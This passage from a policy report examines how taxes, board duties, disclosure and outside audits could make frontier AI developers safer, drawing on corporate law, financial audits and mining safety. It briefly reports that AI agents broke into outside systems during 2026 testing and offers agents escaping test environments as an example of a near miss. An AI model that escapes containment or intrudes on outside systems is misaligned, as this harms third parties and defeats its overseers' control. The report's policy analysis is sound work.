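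Irwin and colleagues fear that AI will reduce tax revenue, lower living standards, widen global inequality and leave citizens with less influence over their governments. They favour taxing tokens because the country where people use a model could collect the tax, even if the developer and its computers were elsewhere. The tax would help countries with no frontier developers share in the gains, but it would give developers no particular reason to secure their models.

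Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, provide much of the economic theory behind this debate. They expect AI to erode taxes on wages first and then taxes on human consumption. Irwin and colleagues reproduce their formula for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of the whole economy:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

In this formula, α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. With ε at 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% of the economy to 18% as α rises from 40% to 80%.

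Korinek and Lockwood do not support a compute tax. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), they distinguish final AI services, which governments could tax much like other consumption, from the productive capital behind them. They have compared a tax on computing resources to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution", according to Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*. They disclose that Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and that the company had no input into their analysis.

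*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025) is an exception to this focus on money. It argues that tax policy can promote safer systems directly, because investment in safety lags far behind investment in capabilities.

### The critics and the replies

Albrecht's main objection is that compute is an input to other products. Economists generally advise governments to tax final goods instead, because a tax on an input distorts how companies produce things and grows as it passes along the supply chain. For example, if a cloud company and a software company each charge 20% more than their costs, a $10 tax on computing adds $14.40 to the final price. The tax would make everything that uses compute more expensive, including drug discovery and weather forecasting.

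This is a strong objection to using compute to raise general revenue. It is weaker against a corrective tax, since taxing an input can be right if its use harms outsiders. Albrecht accepts that principle but thinks compute may also benefit outsiders, through cheaper chips and new inventions for example, which could justify a subsidy. He is wary of claims about externalities in either direction. For safety, the difficulty is that a single rate on all compute taxes weather forecasting at the same rate as a dangerous model.

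Albrecht also doubts that a law could define taxable compute without either taxing every laptop or inviting companies to relabel their work. A tax that began at the thresholds in existing AI laws would spare laptops and most businesses, but developers could still relabel training as testing or stop just below the threshold.

Michel (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, makes the related argument that taxes on capital reduce investment and eventually wages, so workers would bear much of a tax meant to help them. He also disputes that capital has been gaining at labour's expense, noting that labour's share of American net income is close to its historical average of 69%.

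*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that a compute tax would slow productivity growth and push investment abroad. ITIF calculates that labour's share of income would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, whereas it has fallen by about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. ITIF also expects no mass unemployment, because it estimates that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation.

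The blog Bayesian Investor replies to Albrecht that such arguments assume normal times. It proposes a temporary compute tax as insurance against a sudden loss of jobs that cuts tax revenue and leads to a government debt crisis. The tax would come only after higher taxes on consumption, land and company profits had failed to close the budget gap. This answers the appeal to history, because a record of slow change is weak evidence about sudden change. But the proposal's main aim is still to keep the government solvent, and slower adoption of robots is only a minor bonus.

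None of ITIF's four objections concerns severe risk. Even if all four are correct, a tax on dangerous development could be worthwhile, provided officials could find a tax base that rose with the danger. A tax on tokens that paid to retrain every displaced worker might still do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

The critics' point about revenue also depends on what the tax is for. Michel cites an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year and says that even a 100% tax on it would not cover the federal deficit. An oversight levy would need to raise far less. The American standards agency's $73 million request is about 0.005% of that spending, or half a cent on every $100. With a levy that small, it would matter much less that the tax base is a poor measure of danger.

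## Do board duties change what developers do?

A government can put a duty on directors without finding something countable to tax. Directors can ask about the danger itself: what the tests found, how well the company guards its model weights and what managers plan to do next. Whether they act on the answers depends on what a court can hold them to and who can remove them from the board. Delaware's law matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated there.

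### What shareholders have to prove

The duty of oversight dates from 1996. Shareholders of Caremark, a health-care company, had sued its directors over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement and set out what directors owe the company. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes him as calling such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

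The Delaware judge Morgan Zurn explains in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026) that to prove bad faith, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, whether they set up no reporting system or ignored the one they had. Gross negligence, which Delaware courts treat as close to recklessness, is not enough.

Courts have sometimes let these claims go ahead. Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose contaminated ice cream killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because the complaint suggested that the board had made no effort to monitor food safety. In 2021 a lower court let Boeing's shareholders sue over the board's oversight of aircraft safety, after two crashes killed 346 people. The law firm Akerman takes the two rulings to mean that a board cannot remain passive about a risk that is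 critical to the company's business.

In McDonald's (2023), the court extended the duty to officers, so a developer's head of safety could be liable for ignoring safety warnings. But the court dismissed the claims against the company's directors because they had responded to warnings. Courts presume that directors choose their response in good faith.

Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any money recovered goes to the company. They must first ask the board to sue, or give specific facts showing that the directors could not consider the request impartially. The Boeing case ended in a settlement that paid Boeing $237.5 million and changed how its board worked. Compensation for the crashes came from elsewhere, including a criminal settlement in which Boeing agreed to pay more than $2 billion in compensation.

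For an AI developer, this excludes most of the harm. In the report's opening example, an accident causes $10 billion in damage, of which the developer bears $1 billion. Shareholders could ask the directors to repay the company for that $1 billion, but not for the $9 billion that fell on everyone else.

Bankruptcy can change who sues a company's directors. According to Bonadurer, of the law firm Jenner & Block, the Delaware court in September 2025 let most of the oversight claims proceed against former directors and officers of Teligent, a drug company accused of poor compliance with federal drug rules. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis report in *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call* (2025) that the administrator of a bankruptcy plan had brought the case directly. If an accident bankrupted an AI developer, an administrator might sue its directors in the same way, and injured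 people with claims against the company might share in the proceeds.

Such cases remain unusual. In January 2026 the court allowed a suit against a company's directors and chief executive over sexual misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026). In July 2025 an oversight claim against a Meta director reached trial, perhaps the first against a director of a public company to do so, according to a post on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog. As of mid-May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (2026).

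### What the duty changed at Boeing

Boeing is a rare case in which a board can be compared before and after an oversight suit reformed it. Under the settlement, the company set up an aerospace safety committee of independent directors, separated the roles of chief executive and chair, and agreed to have at least three directors with relevant expertise. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. The company also aimed to tell directors about significant safety incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable.

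In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737 at about 15,000 feet, injuring several people. Workers had removed its bolts during a repair, had not put them back and had not recorded the removal. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. In their complaint, the shareholders devoted 95 pages to reports the directors had received, which they called red flags. Zurn treated the reports as evidence that the directors were doing their job.

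A warning counts as a red flag only if it makes the need to act so clear that ignoring it amounts to consciously disregarding the duty. It must also point to the kind of wrongdoing that later caused the harm. Many of Boeing's reports concerned ordinary manufacturing problems, such as inexperienced workers and late parts. The board also responded to them. It approved a $100 million investment in a troubled supplier and, as Larkin, Bookout and Bannon note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026), agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety.

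The first suit therefore changed what Boeing's directors heard about and how often they discussed it, but workers still failed to replace four bolts. The accident doesn't prove that the reforms were useless, because nobody can tell from one company how many other failures the new committee prevented. The second ruling does show, though, that the duty requires little of a board that has a working system.

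### What a safety statute adds

Delaware courts give directors wide discretion over business risks but do not let them knowingly break the law. A statute can therefore remove directors' discretion to take a particular risk by making it illegal to do so.

Suppose tests show that a new model could help a novice build a biological weapon, and the board approves its release because it expects high sales. Without a safety statute, a court would probably treat the decision as a business judgment, as long as the directors honestly thought it served shareholders. But if the company's published framework forbids release after such a result, the release would be illegal, because California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework. Directors who knew the release was illegal could not defend it by arguing that it served shareholders.

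This makes SB 53's small fine a stronger deterrent than its size suggests. A company that cared only about money would skip the tests in the opening example and pay the $1 million. Its directors are not allowed to do this, because a director who knowingly seeks profit by breaking the law is disloyal to the company, even if the profit exceeds the fine.

Directors who choose to pay a corrective tax and release the model breach no duty, so the tax can influence them only through its rate.

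The statute helps only if someone sues, and shareholders have little reason to sue over a breach that made them money. If no accident followed, the company's only loss might be the $1 million fine. A vague framework also contains few specific commitments that a developer's directors could breach.

Directors must also know about the breach. That may be hard to prove for AI, because nobody may fully understand why a model behaves as it does. Bongiorno and colleagues say this complicates both monitoring and inquiries after an incident. Outside audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, could help. If an auditor found that the company was breaking its own framework, a board that had read the finding could hardly claim it didn't know.

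### Who can stop a release at OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each gone further than the law requires by giving some power over the company to people its investors did not choose. Fried and Reiter (2026) call these people guardians and describe both arrangements in detail in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*.

Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight to give each. A director could give profit a weight of 20% or 80%, and a court would accept the decision if the director was informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would approve it.

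Members of the public cannot sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance profit against the public interest. While the company is unlisted, only shareholders who own at least 2% of it can. At the $380 billion valuation that investors gave Anthropic in February 2026, a 2% stake was worth $7.6 billion.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the shares in OpenAI's business and appoints all of its directors. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object, on several conditions. On safety and security matters, the directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair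 must be a foundation director who does not sit on the company's board.

Shareholders other than the foundation can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months, if holders of two thirds of their shares agree. Microsoft owns 27% of the company, or about 36% of the shares outside the foundation. If each share carries one vote, Microsoft can block a removal on its own. The foundation can also replace a removed director immediately, so Fried and Reiter think the removal power is weak.

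Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the company's seven directors but holds no financial stake. Its trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The Trust has no veto over releases, so trustees who wanted to stop one would have to persuade those four directors or replace them. Even the four may not control every decision. They make up 57% of the board, and an unpublished agreement with investors lists matters that can require either 61% of the board or the vote of a particular investor's director.

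Investors can also end the arrangement. A supermajority of stockholders, whose size Anthropic has not disclosed, can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this power a kill switch. Anthropic's seven founders each owned slightly less than 2% of the company in early 2026, or nearly 14% together. If each share carries one vote, they could block such a change on their own if it required a 90% majority, but not if it required 85%. Anthropic has since filed a draft for a public share offering, which would dilute the founders' stakes.

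| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release, besides managers | The board; the foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The board, perhaps subject to the agreement with investors |
| Who appoints the directors | The foundation appoints all of them | The Trust appoints four of seven |
| Who chooses the guardians | The foundation's existing directors | The existing trustees, after consulting the company |
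| Who can remove the guardians from outside | No investor; attorneys general may intervene | A supermajority of stockholders |
| How directors must treat profit | Ignore it on safety and security matters | Balance it against the mission and other interests |

The conditions set by the attorneys general bring OpenAI's structure closer to a governance mandate, because officials outside the company can act if the foundation abandons its mission. It is uncertain whether they would. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita's warning that state attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits properly.

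Anthropic has no comparable outside enforcer. Its legal advisers say that both the company and stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough can enforce the Trust's terms. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) points out that stockholders might sue trustees who cost the company money, but presumably not those who allowed something unsafe but profitable.

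### The crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's directors have tried once to use their power against the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2023 the nonprofit's directors fully controlled the business and had no duty to its investors. They learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened, according to a Wall Street Journal account that Fried and Reiter cite. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with them. They apparently acted partly out of concern that he was selling products too hastily, though personal conflicts may also have mattered.

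Microsoft, which owned 49% of the business, had only a few minutes' notice of Altman's dismissal. It soon offered to hire him and his colleagues, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow him there unless the board resigned. When an executive told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Five days after the dismissal, the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had removed him left.

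The directors had the legal power to do what they did, and nobody had to win a lawsuit to stop them. They lost because the company could not operate without its staff and Microsoft's computers. A legal duty to put safety first would not have changed that dependence. The duty might have helped if it had also bound Microsoft, because employees could not then have escaped the board's caution by moving there.

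### Do guardians do too little?

Tallarita concluded from the crisis that clever structures would struggle to restrain the profit motive, because AI companies need so much cash from investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains how this pressure works. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" to describe how market pressure leads companies to abandon social aims. They were describing public companies whose boards fear a takeover. To prevent such drift, OpenAI and Anthropic limited their shareholders' power, but they also gave employees and suppliers large stakes in future profits.

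These "superstakeholders" want profit as much as any shareholder and have more power, because they can halt the company's work. Between two sales of employees' shares, OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion, so a stake worth $1 million would have grown to about $2.8 million. During the crisis, outside investors were pulling out of a planned sale. Employees therefore had a financial motive as well as loyalty to Altman, and no one can say which mattered more.

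The chapter considers giving employees more shares if the developer meets safety goals over three years and fewer if it does not. The developer could also issue bonds that it would not have to repay if it met its social goals. Both would work like a charge that the company imposed on itself. But somebody would have to measure safety, some dangers will not appear within three years, and few investors would lend on those terms. A company that paid less could also lose its best engineers to a rival that did not tie pay to safety.

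Voluntary structures cannot solve that last problem, because they bind only the companies that choose them. The chapter concludes that citizens who think AI poses serious threats should not leave the solution to private arrangements.

### Or too much?

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little but argue that they may also do too much. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed that a board of largely self-appointed directors would protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement lasted two decades without a public fight. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the distributor everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently.

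Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors nearly wiped out investors and may have made the company less safe. Altman stayed, while Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, reportedly among its most safety-minded researchers, later left to start competitors. Fried and Reiter argue that directors who answered to people with money at stake would probably have avoided both disasters. They favour a kill switch like Anthropic's, and doubt that investors would use it when humanity was really at risk.

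Two companies are a small sample, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, and at one of them the arrangement held for 20 years. The claim that OpenAI became less safe is also hard to check, since nobody knows what the company would have done under a different chief executive or what the departed researchers would have achieved if they had stayed.

One weakness of the kill switch is that investors might not agree that humanity was at risk. A supermajority could remove cautious directors while sincerely believing that the directors were overreacting, like the developer in Guerreiro and colleagues' model that honestly expects less harm than society does. Fried and Reiter recognise that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they say they do not know whether society is better off with OpenAI's more protected guardians.

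They agree on one point with the critics who fear that guardians will do too little. Guardians at only a few companies will achieve little, because rivals without guardians will take up whatever profitable work those companies abandon.

### Do boards distract from regulation?

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita made a broader objection in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), before the AI companies' experiments had drawn much attention. They argued that directors will favour shareholders whatever a company says about its wider purpose, because investors choose most directors and directors are often paid partly in shares. They also warned that if the public believes boards will protect it, pressure for outside regulation may fade.

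The first half of this argument applies less to OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's Trust, whose members do not depend on investors for their seats. The second half could apply more, because an elaborate structure is more reassuring than an ordinary board. A developer could point to its trustees when legislators propose an approval rule.

The record so far gives this fear only limited support. California, New York and Illinois passed safety laws after OpenAI and Anthropic had set up their guardians, although nobody knows whether the laws would otherwise have come sooner or been stricter. Two attorneys general also used their existing powers to strengthen OpenAI's structure. OpenAI had planned for its foundation to give up control of the business, but dropped that plan after talks with their offices.

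Hart and Zingales give a reason to want responsible boards even where regulation exists. Government cannot write a rule for every harm, and some harms are easier to prevent than to repair. It is better not to burn coal, for example, than to clean the air afterwards. The same is true of a dangerous model, which a developer may be unable to recall once people have copied it. But this argument supports adding board duties to regulation, while Bebchuk and Tallarita object to treating those duties as a substitute for it.

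### What the pauses of 2026 can show

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems while developers were testing them. OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some of their training, and OpenAI shelved a planned release. Developers will therefore sometimes give up time and revenue once a danger is visible.

A paused release does not prove that board duties caused the pause. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but managers can also do so on their own. A decision by the committee would be direct evidence that the 2025 structure had an effect. If managers made the decision, they might have acted because they expected the committee to step in. But the structure might also have been irrelevant, because they might equally have feared lawsuits, prosecution or the loss of customers, which would worry managers at any company.

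The pauses also did not depend on a firm promise to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its policy of stopping work on models it classed as dangerous. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter quote, it would no longer stop if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. Anthropic still paused some training later that year.

Board records would help settle who decided. Shareholders of a Delaware company can demand some of its books and records before they sue, and the Boeing case made public which reports the directors had received and when. Shareholders of an AI developer could use the same right. To isolate the effect of a legal duty, though, researchers would also have to compare developers under the duty with similar ones that were not, and all the leading developers face much the same commercial and political pressure.

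The incidents make the directors' legal position clearer. One break-in is an obvious warning of another, so it meets the requirement that a red flag resemble the harm that follows. Directors who learned of the first and did nothing might be acting in bad faith, especially if the break-in was illegal. Directors who ordered a pause would have a good defence even if the pause was too short, because Delaware courts generally do not treat a failed remedy as bad faith. The duty therefore gives a board a strong reason to respond to an incident and record its response, but much less reason to make sure the response is enough.

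## Do disclosure and outside audits improve safety?

Directors can judge whether a company's response to a safety risk is enough only from what managers tell them, and regulators, customers and courts usually know even less. Disclosure and outside audits can give all of them more information, but their effect on safety depends on what people do with it.

### How disclosure could work

A developer that reports weak safeguards might lose sales or find it harder to raise money, and managers who expect this have a reason to fix the safeguards first. This works only if customers and investors can understand the report, compare it with those of other companies, and care about the danger. A bank choosing between two chatbots may worry about leaks of its own data but care little about whether either model could help someone build a weapon.

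Disclosure also gives regulators and courts a standard to enforce, because they can compare what a company promised with what it did. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that a court could use a published AI safety standard, even a voluntary one, to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. It cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat that carried no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. For this to work with AI, the standard has to be specific enough that a breach can be identified, and someone with the right to sue has to find out about the breach.

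Finally, managers may attend to a problem because they have to report it. In 1986 Congress required American companies to publish their releases of toxic chemicals. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash 2006) describes managers who were shocked to find their companies at or near the top of the government's list of polluters and then set goals, trained staff and monitored releases. Reporting has this effect only when managers had not looked at the problem before and are willing to pay for a remedy.

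### What mines did when investors could see their records

Some of the best evidence on disclosure comes from American mines. In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a provision in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. It required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety citations in their financial reports, and to file a notice within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger. The mine regulator already published the citations on its website, but it listed them separately for each mine, and few people visited the site.

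*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines owned by the 151 companies under the rule with mines whose owners were not registered. After the rule took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the first group relative to the second, and injuries fell by 13%. The fall in injuries is more important, because a mine could reduce citations by learning to please inspectors. But coal mines under the rule also produced less per hour of work, which raised their labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

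Public anger after the disaster might have pushed the registered companies to improve even without the rule. Christensen and colleagues therefore looked at an earlier law, passed after similar accidents in 2006, that applied to every mine. Mines owned by registered companies reacted to it in the same way as other mines. Injuries and citations in the two groups also followed similar trends in the ten years before the disclosure rule.

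Investors seem to have been part of the reason. When a company filed notice of an imminent danger, its share price fell by 0.41% on average. For a company worth $100 billion, that would be a loss of $410 million, or 410 times SB 53's maximum fine for a violation. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment. The journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), still gives greater awareness of safety problems as the likely explanation.

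AI developers differ from these mine owners in ways that could weaken the effect. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded when SB 53 took effect, and investors in a company like Google have many concerns besides AI safety. Government inspectors also visit surface mines at least twice a year and underground mines at least four times, so investors could compare mining companies using the inspectors' records instead of the companies' own. SB 53 does not provide for such inspections.

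The study also doesn't show whether the rule prevented disasters. Christensen and colleagues cite a count of five mining disasters in the United States between 2000 and 2014. At that rate, about 33 would occur in a century. If the rule cut disasters by 13%, as it did injuries, there would be about 29, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Measuring an effect on AI catastrophes would be even harder because they have no such record.

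Near misses are the usual substitute for data on disasters. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, which concludes a study of pipelines and offshore drilling by American scientific advisers, recommends that regulators and companies collect data on them. It warns that near misses may not track disasters closely enough to serve as legal targets, but says they can help a regulator see whether its rules are working. For AI, near misses could include agents that break out of a test environment without doing much damage. A developer's incident reports may therefore be more useful than its general statements about safety.

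### When companies have to write a plan

American state laws on toxic chemicals are the closest parallel to a duty to publish a safety framework. In the 1990s, 14 states began requiring plants to review their processes and plan how to pollute less. In Massachusetts, a state-authorised planner must certify that the plan meets the law's criteria.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare plants that were required by law to plan how to prevent pollution with plants that were not. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more pounds and were more likely to change their processes to create less waste. A duty to plan can therefore change conduct even when the law sets no target for the plan.

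Part of the explanation may be that using fewer chemicals saves money. A plant manager who finds a leak or a wasteful process has a reason to fix it whether or not anyone is checking. Some AI safety measures also benefit the developer. Securing model weights, for example, protects its most valuable asset. But writing a plan to delay a profitable release for two months would not remove the resistance to carrying it out.

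Bennear's measure also relies on plants' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of these state programmes, points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. The same problem would arise with AI incidents. If developers reported twice as many in the second year of a law, the cause might be more dangerous models or more honest reporting.

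The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* warns, citing Bennear and others, that planning can become a paperwork exercise once managers have dealt with the easier problems. Some people in the offshore oil industry call this "pencil-whipping", meaning keeping extensive records that have little to do with what happens on the platform. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found that companies in Japan's nuclear industry overlooked uncomfortable facts about safety while complying with formal procedures before the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

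Some companies also avoid the duty altogether. The National Academies describe small firms that moved hazardous chemicals off-site to stay below the threshold at which they had to write a plan. Some of the chemicals ended up in unsafe storage, so the rule increased the danger it was meant to reduce. An AI developer could similarly divide its work among companies too small to need a framework, although California counts affiliates' revenue when measuring a company's size.

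### What audits of financial controls achieved

Outside audits of companies' internal controls have the longest history in financial reporting. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting each year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

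Companies with less than $75 million of publicly traded shares could delay complying with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), so researchers could compare companies on either side of that threshold. Iliev (*The Effect of SOX Section 404*, 2010) found that companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously. Compliance was also expensive, and on balance the rule reduced the market value of small companies.

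Congress later permanently exempted small companies from needing an outside auditor's opinion. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that this saved them $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But it also estimated that some of these companies had weak controls that they did not disclose or repair, which lowered their earnings by a total of $719 million. These findings do not necessarily conflict with Iliev's, which cover the first years, when companies had to set up and document their systems. The later study looked at what small companies lost by continuing without an auditor's opinion.

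These results suggest that an outside auditor finds problems that managers miss or prefer not to mention. They are weaker evidence on whether an auditor could recognise a dangerous model. Accountants have detailed rules on how to record a sale, and later corrections to the accounts show where the controls failed. An AI auditor can check that a developer tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, and that the right person approved the result, but there is no equally settled way to check that the test would have detected this ability.

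### What developers' safety frameworks promise

Disclosure and audits can also achieve little if a company hasn't promised much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 25% on one it partly addressed, and 100% on one where it met the highest standard.

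Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%, so the typical framework fell short of partly addressing the average criterion. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54%. On governance alone, it would have scored 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Boards and auditors have done this kind of work in other industries for decades, so developers could improve their governance without waiting for new science.

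| Score, % | Overall | Board oversight of risk | Internal audit | Outside audit or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 90 | 0 | 50 |
| G42 | 24 | 10 or less | 25 | 90 |
| Meta | 21 | 10 or less | 0 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 10 or less | 10 | 10 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 10 or less | 50 | 10 |
| xAI | 16 | 10 or less | 10 | 10 |
| Cohere | 8 | 10 or less | 0 | 25 |

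Stelling and colleagues report that only three of the twelve had oversight by a risk committee of the board, and even that count is generous. OpenAI's framework lets its Safety and Security Committee demand reports and says the board can reverse a decision. The framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves final decisions to the board or a risk management committee. Anthropic's board receives reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, but the framework names no risk committee, so it scored only 25%.

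These scores measure what companies publish rather than what they do, so a careless company can score well by promising a lot, while a careful one that publishes little will score badly. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of the model and its test results) even though it had committed in its framework to sharing such results. Raters also disagree. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it looked at research and other evidence as well as frameworks. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasons for every score so that readers can check them.

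Vague wording is the biggest obstacle to using frameworks as a legal standard. In many frameworks, the company says it "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, without saying who decides. xAI's framework became vaguer between February and August 2025. In the first version, xAI said what it would do and promised that outside teams would test its safeguards, but in the second it mostly said what it may do and dropped that promise. SB 53 did not cause these changes, because they came before it became law. However, the law gives other developers a reason to make similar changes, since a company can be fined for breaking a firm promise in its framework, while a promise to consider something is hard to break.

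### The first year of California's law

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and so far it is easier to see what companies publish than whether they behave differently. Anthropic published a separate framework in December 2025 to comply with the law, but Stelling and colleagues considered it less comprehensive than the company's existing voluntary policy, so they scored the older policy instead.

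The law also did not stop Anthropic from loosening its voluntary pause policy in February 2026, but Anthropic explained the change at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with xAI and Google DeepMind, which changed their frameworks in 2025 without giving clear reasons. Without those reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. SB 53 should help, because it requires large developers to publish their reasons within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks.

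The incident reports that developers send to the state would be better evidence, but the public can't see them yet. California's emergency services office must publish summaries starting in January 2027, but with the companies' names removed, so investors and customers won't be able to punish a particular developer for its incidents, as mine investors could. The reports can still help the state enforce the law and may make managers pay attention.

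The number of penalties will not show whether the law works. If the attorney general fines nobody, companies may be keeping their promises, or their promises may be too vague to break. Someone has to examine companies' internal practices to find out which.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An outside auditor who depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. The experiment instead assigned auditors at random to about half of 473 plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors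 were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether the payment or the repeated measurements mattered more. Checking an AI audit would be harder than measuring smoke a second time. But a regulator could ask another team to rerun some of an auditor's tests on the same model, chosen without warning the auditor or the developer.

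The White House accord leaves the choice of auditor to the companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a critical gap in the accord because it has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence and conflicts of interest. In her example, a firm agrees to a narrow assessment, finds nothing wrong and issues a favourable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, and if the firm also helped to design the controls, it has checked its own work. Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assessments, and strict rules on accreditation would probably bring it business. Her examples are still sound, and the Gujarat results support her concern about independence.

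Regulators sometimes rely on auditors because they can't hire enough experts. The American offshore safety agency has about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, according to the National Academies, so it requires operators to hire independent auditors to review their safety management every three years. The agency still needs people who can judge whether those auditors are competent. California faces the same difficulty under its new laws on auditors, since it has to decide who is qualified to assess a frontier model.

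### What can the auditor check, and what happens next?

An independent auditor can still be limited to checking something easy. Anthropic's framework, which scored well when outsiders assessed it, committed the company to an independent review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. The reviewer could confirm that a safety report reached the chief executive without judging whether the report's conclusion was right. The audits that Illinois will require are similarly limited, because they check a developer only against its own framework.

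A stricter audit would use a standard that the company did not write. Desai points to a joint service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, an AI standards and insurance company. The service combines an ordinary review of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. This may work well for common failures, such as an agent that leaks customers' data. For catastrophic risks, experts would first have to agree on what a good test is.

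The auditor also needs access. An auditor who sees only documents can check that a test took place, but one who can use the model without its safeguards and read the developer's records of earlier tests can look for dangers the developer missed. This access creates some risk, because each outsider who has it might leak the model. The auditor must also be free to report what they find. None of the twelve frameworks promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

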